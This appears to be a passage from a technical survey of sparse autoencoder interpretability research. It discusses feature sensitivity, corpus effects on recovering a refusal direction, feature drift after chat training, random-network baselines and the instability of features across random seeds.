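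About 30% of the generated texts also had five or fewer tokens before the point where the feature should have fired. This left little context, because a feature's activation depends only on the current token and those before it. These texts failed to activate the feature more often than the rest, although most still activated it. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think texts that began with the trigger may explain three of these cases.

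### Would a person notice the difference?

A feature might also score badly because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with activating examples of a feature, without knowing where each text came from. Of these texts, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating examples and 16 were generated for a different feature. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

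The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated only one failed text "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for other features "weakly related" or "unrelated", so they weren't simply being generous. GPT-4.1-mini hadn't passed the test by copying either, because a generated text and an activating example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of comparisons, slightly less often than two activating examples did (3.7%).

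This is good evidence that bad writing did not cause most of the failures, but the check was small. It used only 24 real examples, so one different rating would have changed the 83% by about four points, the whole gap between the two figures. At least one author helped with the annotation, though blinding reduces the risk of bias.

The annotators could judge only the similarities they could see. Suppose all 15 watermelon examples came from news stories and the feature responded only to watermelons in the news. A watermelon sorbet recipe would look like a fair test to a person, even though the feature should not activate on it. The test would score this feature the same as one that missed the recipe for no discernible reason.

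### Wider SAEs miss more

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The average feature therefore missed 13–15% of similar texts in the larger SAEs, roughly double the 6–8% in the smaller ones. The decline in sensitivity remained after they reweighted the features so that each SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. Absorption is one likely cause, but the test doesn't identify why a feature failed.

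They also tested 112 smaller SAEs from SAEBench, a public benchmark, covering seven types and two language models. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 80, sensitivity fell with width in all seven types. However, the differences were tiny. Averaged over all levels of L0, the Gemma SAEs scored 0.984 at a width of about 4,000, and the different types scored between 0.978 and 0.986 at about 65,000. The stronger evidence for a decline therefore comes from Gemma Scope, which covers one layer of one model and one type of SAE.

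An average can also hide which features are unreliable. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) criticise scores that give every feature equal weight, because a few features account for much of an SAE's activity. In the median SAE they examined, the ten most frequently firing features, out of thousands, contributed 7.8% of the total activation on an input. An SAE with an average sensitivity of 0.86 could still have unreliable features among its most active ones, which matters to a researcher tracing how the model reached an answer. An auditor who relies on one rare feature needs to test it separately, because neither a weighted nor an unweighted average would reveal much about it.

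### The features that were left out

Tian and colleagues tested only features that met two conditions. A feature had to have at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens, or about one in every 133,000 tokens, which excludes rare features. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its examples after they were cut down to short passages. In Gemma Scope, the second condition excluded 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million.

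The second condition raised average sensitivity in the SAEBench collection from 0.830 to 0.983. Most of the apparent failures therefore came from features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of the texts that had originally activated them.

Excluding such features is reasonable because a feature might depend on something mentioned a paragraph earlier, which a passage of about 20 tokens would leave out. Its failure to activate would then reflect a limitation of the test, not insensitivity. But many of the excluded features may really be erratic, and we can't tell how many. The figure of 82 out of 1,347 applies to fairly common features that work on short passages, and the rate across the whole SAE could be higher or lower.

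The exclusions also make it harder to compare widths, because the results cover only about a fifth of the features in the million-feature autoencoder but about half of those in the 65,000-feature one. If the excluded features are generally less sensitive, the true decline is steeper than the reported one. Tian and colleagues still found a decline with other cutoffs for the second condition, so the choice of 90% doesn't explain it.

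### Paraphrases and adjectives

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a feature's sensitivity as how often it stayed active when a text on which it fired was paraphrased. When the width of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 increased from 3,072 to 12,288 and *k* from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, and that of common features fell from 0.998 to 0.956.

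They then varied width and *k* separately, with three values of each. These are the averages for rare features:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

In these results, allowing more active features makes rare features less reliable, and width hardly matters. Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with sensitivity falling as width grew and rising with L0 (the number of active features).

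The way TopK works suggests an explanation. A feature that barely makes the top *k* can drop out when a paraphrase slightly changes the scores. In one example, a feature fell from 128th place to 155th and became inactive, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's content. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A higher *k* lets in more borderline activations, which count against a feature when they disappear. Tian and colleagues mostly started from a feature's strongest activations, so their test would have included few borderline cases. This could reconcile the two results, though nobody has tested it directly.

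Another difference is that Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE. Their "rare" features also fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, far more often than Tian and colleagues required. A paraphrase is a harsher test for some features, since a feature for the word "watermelon" should stop firing if the new version says "the fruit". And when Huang and colleagues kept *k* at 64 in SAEs for the larger Gemma 2 9B, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 did lower the sensitivity of rare features, from 0.672 to 0.647. The effect of width is therefore still uncertain and may depend on the model and the type of SAE.

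They also changed the training so that active features stay ranked above their competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The change didn't help in Gemma 2 9B.

Even adding an adjective can deactivate many features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", looking only at the features active on the noun. Between 20% and 60% of the original features typically became inactive, and the share grew as they added more adjectives. They had expected the original features to stay active and some new ones to join them, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Matryoshka SAEs lost features in much the same way, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

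The model may still represent the shovel after these features turn off. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing, usually on the noun itself. Bolik and colleagues also counted every feature active on the noun, whatever its label, so the 20% to 60% range is not the failure rate of features labelled "shovel". It does show how much a reading can depend on a detail that has little to do with the concept. People can also exploit this kind of instability. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that deliberate changes to an input can alter SAE readings across several models and datasets.

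## The refusal feature: how the training corpus decides what is found

An SAE may have no clear feature for a concept simply because the concept was rare in its training text. Refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful instructions, is a good test case because researchers can find a direction for it without an SAE and then check how much of that direction an SAE recovers. In 2024, researchers ran this test on two SAEs that differed only in their training text.

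Both SAEs were trained on activations from the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large general collection of mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations with chatbots. The researchers put each Pile document into the model's chat format as if it were a user's instruction, so both training sets included the markers that this format places around each turn.

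On the usual measures, each SAE did better on its own kind of text:

| | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat SAE | 81% | 74% |
| Pile SAE | 75% | 81% |

The Pile SAE still explained three-quarters of the variance on chats, so someone who checked only this figure would have had little reason to worry about how it handled refusal.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

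Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activation space largely controls whether it refuses. To find this direction, the researchers took the activations at the end of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{x}_{harmful} - \bar{x}_{harmless}$$

They then replaced each activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and took the same difference. The decoder's offset is the same in both averages and cancels out, which leaves a sum over features:

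$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_{i,\,harmful} - \bar{f}_{i,\,harmless}\right) d_i$$

The number in brackets is the feature's coefficient. It is positive if the feature fires more strongly on harmful instructions and negative if it fires more strongly on harmless ones.

The chat SAE's version of the direction was much closer to the original than the Pile SAE's, although the chat SAE had fewer active features per token on chats (57, compared with 75). Even an SAE trained only on the users' instructions, without the replies, did better than the Pile SAE, although it had only a quarter as much training data (about 100 million tokens).

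The researchers also tested how many features each SAE needed to approximate *r*. They ranked features by the size of their coefficients, took the top *k*, and found the weighted sum of those features' directions closest to *r*. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to get closer to *r* than the chat SAE did with one.

That figure probably makes the Pile SAE look somewhat worse than it is. The ranking favours features that fire very differently on the two sets of instructions, but their directions may have little in common with *r*. The Pile feature most similar to *r* wasn't among the top three in the ranking, whereas the chat SAE's most similar feature came first. With better-chosen Pile features, fewer than 32 might have been enough. However, regardless of the ranking, the Pile SAE's most similar feature was much less similar to *r* than the chat SAE's.

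### Newlines in chemistry text

The researchers then looked at the texts that most strongly activated the top three features of each SAE, using about four million tokens of chats:

| SAE | Feature | Coefficient | What it fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.55 | Format markers after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 16770 | 0.92 | The same, often where the request is sexual |
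| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | Format markers after a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 9542 | 1.18 | Format markers, but often after the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 26531 | 0.99 | Newlines and sometimes format markers, often in chemistry text |
| Pile | 12276 | −0.84 | Format markers after a harmless instruction |

Analysts who choose features by comparing two sets of text can mislabel them. Feature 26531 has the second-largest coefficient in the Pile SAE, so an analyst might label it "harmful request" without looking further, but it also fires on line breaks in a discussion of chemistry. Perhaps some of the harmful instructions concerned chemicals and the chat format added a line break after them, but this is a guess.

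The Pile feature most similar to the refusal direction was a different feature, 25271. It often fires on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appear in the instruction. The researchers thought it probably represented references to harm in general. If so, it would presumably also fire on a harmless question about the history of terrorism, and the label "refusal" would be far too broad. Steering with the best chat feature also affected the model's refusals more than steering with 25271.

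The chat feature's label is also uncertain. In the 64 pairs, the harmful instructions are also the ones the model tends to refuse, so the comparison can't show whether the feature represents harmful requests or refusal. Cases where the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one would help distinguish the two. The researchers described feature 25840 as fairly clean, but they called their inspection shallow and warned that their interpretations might be wrong.

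### The corpus or the model?

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The researchers trained two more SAEs on activations from the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one using the Pile and one using the chats. They tested both on the refusal direction from the chat model, as before.

The SAE trained on the base model with chat data recovered the refusal direction *r* better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. It also had a feature more similar to *r* than any in the other SAE. For this task, the training text mattered more than the version of the model.

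The evidence comes from one very small model, one type of SAE (ReLU) and one SAE for each combination of model and corpus. SAEs trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random weights, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, measures how many features two SAEs share, counting a feature as matched if the other SAE has one pointing in nearly the same direction. When only the random starting weights differed, about 55% to 83% of features matched, depending on the width and the corpus. When the corpora differed, only 6% to 29% matched. The highest figure was for the Pile and RedPajama, which are both large general collections. These results make it unlikely that chance explains the whole difference between the chat and Pile SAEs, although another chat SAE might not have had an exact equivalent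 of feature 25840. They also suggest that many features reflect the text as much as the model. SAEs trained on random networks raise this worry more directly.

### How common must a concept be?

The researchers suspected that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than in chats, and too rare for an SAE with about 32,000 features to learn a feature for them. They didn't count the instructions, but this explanation fits what Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

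Claude can name every London borough, but the 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60% of them. To look for a borough's feature, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the borough's name, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a person judge whether any of the five automatic labels specifically described that borough. This method would miss a borough whose feature ranked sixth or had a vague label, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

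They then compared the presence of features with how often concepts occurred in the training data, using 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals or foods in each category. Common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below 1 divided by the number of "alive" features, those that fire at least occasionally. This gives the following rough thresholds:

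| Width | Alive features | Even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | About once in a million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | About once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | About once in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion alive features to learn a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If an SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

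For an SAE with 32,768 features, the threshold would be about one in 33,000 tokens. Suppose a harmful request occurs once in 20,000 tokens of chats but once in a million tokens of web text. The rule then predicts a feature for it in the chat SAE but not in the Pile SAE, even though the Pile SAE's training data would contain 400 such requests. However, the rule comes from concepts that a single word can name, and nobody has shown that it holds for concepts like harmful requests.

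Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether their SAEs' training data or Claude's affected which concepts had features, because the two datasets were very similar. A rare concept might lack a feature because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data or because Claude represented it weakly. The refusal experiment helps separate these explanations because it changed the SAE's corpus but kept the same model, and it shows that the SAE's corpus makes a difference, at least for refusal.

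A missing feature also doesn't mean that the reconstruction lacks the concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor who searches the labels for "New York City" would find nothing, and could wrongly conclude that the SAE doesn't represent the city.

### Adding more of the relevant text

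Widening an SAE until it covers every rare concept takes a lot of compute and tends to increase absorption. Making a concept more common in the training text takes less compute. Anthropic's interpretability team added synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training data and reported that the SAE learned more features on the subject. In later work, classifiers built on features from SAEs trained this way also performed better.

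In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a way to adapt a general SAE to a subject using only a few examples. They use the examples to search a large corpus for similar documents, then continue training the SAE on those documents. For physics, they started with about 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. The resulting SAE had features associated with many more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

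They also tested whether such features are useful for removing a bias. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. They then removed features that contributed to this shortcut and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in both professions. Before any features were removed, its accuracy was only 24.4% on the group where it did worst. The figures below give the worst-group accuracy afterwards:

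| | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full width (32,768 features) | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full width, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Cut to 4,096, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The specialised SAE needed only five example biographies and eight million tokens of retrieved text. At full width, its 12.5-point advantage shrank to half a point after the classifier was retrained, so it would have added little for someone who already planned to retrain. When the SAE had few features, the advantage was much larger and persisted better after retraining, as expected from the frequency argument.

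This is evidence that the specialised features are useful, but it doesn't test their labels. Muhamed and colleagues used each feature's measured effect on the classifier to choose which ones to remove, without asking a person to read them. They also note that poor starting examples could lead the search to the wrong text, and the SAE would then miss the intended concepts or inherit the examples' biases.

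### An SAE for medicine

Other researchers train the whole SAE on a single subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope SAEs did.

They also examined the SAEs' reconstruction errors. If a linear function of the activations can predict an SAE's error, the SAE has probably missed some directions it could have learned. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and harder to predict linearly, which suggests that these SAEs missed fewer such directions.

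Some of this advantage is expected, because an SAE tends to do better on the kind of text it was trained on. The chat SAE explained about six points more variance than the Pile SAE on chats, and trailed it by a similar margin on the Pile. The medical SAEs' gain is larger, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on other kinds of text.

The features also look more useful for medicine. O'Neill and colleagues list examples from their SAE that include features for infectious mononucleosis, loss of taste and hair cells in the ear. Their examples from Gemma Scope include features for the word "often", forms of the verb "use" and the articles "a" and "an". The automatic scores measure how well a label predicts its feature, and they are above 0.9 in both lists, so they don't show which features would interest a doctor.

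One of the medical examples, the "lapse feature", fires on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. These conditions have little in common except part of a word, so training on medical text doesn't guarantee that features will represent medical concepts. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance exam questions, and a feature for mononucleosis could depend on how such questions describe it. Its label would need testing on hospital records before anyone used it there. Labels from general text need the same testing because they can fail on clinical notes.

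The amount of training text may be a problem too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, across four types of SAE and three language models. Reconstruction often neared its final quality with much less than the full amount, but the features kept becoming more reproducible as the data increased. Good reconstruction after 50 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same medical features. The choice of text also matters, since random samples generally gave better reconstruction, while samples chosen for diversity often gave better scores for automatic labels.

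### More splitting in a narrow corpus

Training an SAE on specialised text could also make overly specific features more common. If medical text makes up 1% of a general corpus, a medical concept is about 100 times as frequent in a purely medical corpus. For that concept, the effect should resemble making a general SAE 100 times wider. The SAE could then learn separate features for many kinds of infection, and the general "infection" feature might stop firing on the common kinds, just as "starts with S" stopped firing on "short".

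O'Neill and colleagues argue the opposite, that training an SAE on a narrow subject lets it use its features for meaningful concepts and so reduces splitting and absorption. But their main comparisons cover reconstruction, labels and the remaining error, and don't measure how often a general feature misses a specific case. They also point out that the standard first-letter test isn't useful for medicine. A better test would check whether a broad medical feature activates on clear examples of each subtype.

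Muhamed and colleagues provide some indirect support for the worry about splitting. Their specialised SAEs reconstructed activations better, but the labels were no better at predicting the features than the labels for an SAE trained further on general text. Muhamed and colleagues connect this result to earlier evidence that wider SAEs have finer features that are harder to interpret.

Their proposed solution changes the training so that the texts with the highest loss count for more. If $L_j$ is the usual SAE loss on example *j* in a batch of *N*, training minimises

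$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{tL_j}\right)$$

The tilt *t* controls how much weight the worst examples get. With two losses of 1 and 3, a tilt near 0 gives their average, 2. A tilt of 1 gives about 2.4 and a tilt of 10 gives about 2.9, close to the larger loss. A rare concept that the SAE reconstructs badly therefore has much more influence than it would in an average.

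Specialised SAEs trained this way had broader features and covered more rare words, and their labels were more predictive. Muhamed and colleagues say this trades precision for recall and gives less fine control over individual concepts. The higher recall may suit an analyst who wants to detect every instance of a concept, but the method takes more computation and can be unstable at a high tilt.

Even when an SAE is trained on the right text, a single feature may be a poor detector. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals). Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak. A single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could fit them, but did worse than the probes on new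 kinds of jailbreak. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap, so a lack of chats in the original corpus can't explain all of it.

### What a feature means after chat training

Many public SAEs are trained on base models, while the models people want to audit are usually chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them unchanged to the chat versions.

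Reconstruction got only moderately worse. Switching from web text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about five percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another two or three, so the text again mattered more than the model version. The Qwen models showed little change from either switch, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in their base models' training data.

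But the active features could differ even when reconstruction was good. Galichin and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same web text and looked at the tokens where their activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. For these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. These SAEs allow 100 active features per token, so about 18 to 67 of them were the same in both versions.

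They call this feature drift. The SAE's weights stay fixed, but chat training changes its input activations, so a feature can start to fire in different places. Some of the low overlap comes from choosing the tokens where the models differed most. As in the paraphrase tests, some features near the TopK cutoff may also have dropped out even if the model wasn't using any concept in a new way.

In Gemma 2 2B, they then chose the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features were in both sets. The features chosen from the chat model approximated the refusal direction better (cosine similarity 0.51 versus 0.34), and intervening on them affected refusals much more.

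The two sets of measurements used different prompt formats, because the base model has no chat format. One set was taken at a line break and the other at a format marker, and this alone could have changed which features were active. The figure of five out of 64 may therefore overstate the effect of chat training. The comparison on identical web text doesn't have this problem.

The top single feature from the chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. This SAE was trained on web text, like the Pile SAE, so the result suggests that a clear refusal feature is also hard to find in a larger model and with a different type of SAE. Galichin and colleagues did not repeat the test with an SAE trained on chats, so the result doesn't confirm that training on chats would have solved the problem.

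A feature label that is accurate for the base model may be wrong for the chat model. After chat training, a feature with no particular connection to refusal in the base model could fire on harmful requests, and a feature labelled "harmful request" could fire on them less often. Collecting new activating examples from the chat model would reveal many such changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* finds that even reconstruction doesn't always transfer well, depending on the model and how it was finetuned, although some features may still carry over when the SAE as a whole performs poorly.

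## Features from random networks: telling the model from its data

An SAE can find some regularities in text even if the language model has learned nothing about them. To attribute a feature to the model's learning, a researcher therefore needs to compare the model with one that has learned nothing. The simplest choice is a network with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

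- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that two occurrences of "bomb" have nothing in common

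They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the scoring model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. An analyst couldn't have told from these numbers alone which SAE came from the trained model.

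The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rise with size because larger SAEs have more specific features, whose firing is easier to predict. If so, a high average score may partly reflect how narrow the features are.

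### Features for single tokens

The features themselves were different. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took each feature's top-activating examples and calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires only on "bomb" has entropy $H = 0$, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has $H = 3$.

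In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. Their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

It makes sense that a random network would have such features, because even an untrained model gives each token its own fixed embedding, which the residual stream carries forward. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "bomb". The label "the word *bomb*" will be accurate and score well, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has learned something about bombs.

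Entropy can't replace the label score, however, because the control had consistently high entropy even though its features were close to unpredictable. A feature with both a high score and high entropy is better evidence of learning than a feature with only one of them, but Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

### Why random weights preserve structure

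Part of the explanation may be that the input is already in superposition. Suppose each input vector is a sparse combination of concept directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ hasn't, so the same few concepts are present and an SAE may be able to find them. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but in a small example the structure remained after these steps too.

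Random layers may also produce output that looks sparser than their input. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through an untrained two-layer network and found that, at the same accuracy, an SAE could represent the output more sparsely than the input. This happened even when the input was random and unstructured. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in a full language model.

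Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models. Their evidence comes from one family of models, one corpus and one labelling model. In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may differ because many of its concepts correspond to rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare on the board.

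An analyst could test a single feature by checking whether an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model has a feature that fires on the same texts. If it does, the original feature is weak evidence of what the model learned.

### Random parts in the SAE

A related test leaves the language model alone and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

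- A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with the starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which texts a feature responds to, and training adjusts only the feature's threshold and the decoder.

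They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, mainly using the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features. The table gives their averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classification with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
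| Classification with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The classification tests cover subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, and random guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers transfer feature activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

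Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Some features of the frozen SAEs had labels that sound quite abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the frozen SAEs as matching the trained ones. Their main comparison uses the best frozen version for each test, and no single version did well on everything. The frozen decoder, for instance, came closest on classification with one feature but was clearly worse at editing. In their significance tests, which also cover another layer of the model and Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-feature classification and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per group, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence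 that the SAEs are equally good.

Still, the gaps are small. An SAE with entirely random directions scored 0.69 where a trained one scored 0.72, so a score around 0.7 on this test can't show that a feature's direction means anything. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of features explains much of this result. Among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one.

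### How random were the frozen SAEs?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking results, but it leaves more room for learning than the name suggests. Suppose a feature's direction starts as a random unit vector $r$, and the concept it could usefully represent has the direction $u$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, $r$ and $u$ will be almost at right angles. Training can then move the feature to

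$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This direction satisfies the rule because its cosine similarity with $r$ is 0.8. But its similarity with $u$ is now 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions. In the spelling experiment, a feature with a similarity of only 0.12 carried a word's first letter.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary concept's direction. The calculation is correct, but a feature can be useful at a lower similarity. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still permits a similarity of about 0.31. Under that limit, variance explained fell to 0.69, while the scores for one-feature classification (0.64) and editing (0.68) fell only a little.

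The label scores need similar care because a label describes when a feature fires, which the encoder controls. The SAEs with frozen and soft-frozen decoders both had fully trained encoders, so their features could learn to fire on sensible sets of texts. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the better control for labels. Its gap was much larger, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. A feature with a random response pattern can therefore get a convincing label, though most did not.

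One objection to the comparison is that SAEs may represent concepts through groups of features, so testing single features is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer features one at a time. They also point to the five-feature test, where the best frozen SAE trailed the trained one by 3.0% to 7.9%, depending on the model, layer and type of SAE. These gaps are often larger than those in the single-feature test, which gives the objection some support.

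They also tested four types of ordinary SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them common, while TopK recovered 43%. The artificial concepts occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text. On real activations, TopK had no comparable advantage over its frozen versions.

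The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE and comparing the gap on each test separately.

### A different random seed

If a feature reflects something definite in the model, we might expect a second SAE to find it too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

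Features have no natural order, so feature 500 in one SAE may correspond to feature 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

Two TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. An earlier post from EleutherAI, the authors' research group, gave 53% for a very similar pair of Pythia SAEs, so the exact percentages aren't firm. When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

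Several choices affected the result:

| Change | Effect on the shared fraction |
|---|---|
| More features | Lower |
| More active features per token | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | Higher |

Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recurred, but those SAEs were smaller. The instability therefore varies among SAEs and is worst in wide TopK SAEs, which are common in current work.

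Features that recurred in more SAEs had better label scores on average, but some that didn't recur also scored well. One of these, labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Both SAEs also had a feature for adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", with a similarity of 0.97. Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs as illustrations, so they aren't evidence that narrow features are generally less stable. The paper did find that the features that fire least often tended to lack counterparts, although some frequent ones lacked them too.

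A feature that appears with only one seed may still describe a real pattern. As the example of coloured shapes showed, an SAE can divide the same information in several ways with similar training loss, and the starting weights may determine which one it learns. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, later work by Gerasimov and colleagues supports this view. They found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that these features lie within small subspaces that recur across seeds. Apparently, SAEs trained with different seeds find the same subspaces but divide them into different features.

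An analyst who reports that a model has "three features for Supreme Court citations", or none, may be describing only one SAE training run. Even a feature that recurs with every seed may not reflect anything the model learned, because we'd expect a feature for a common token to recur in SAEs trained on a random network too.

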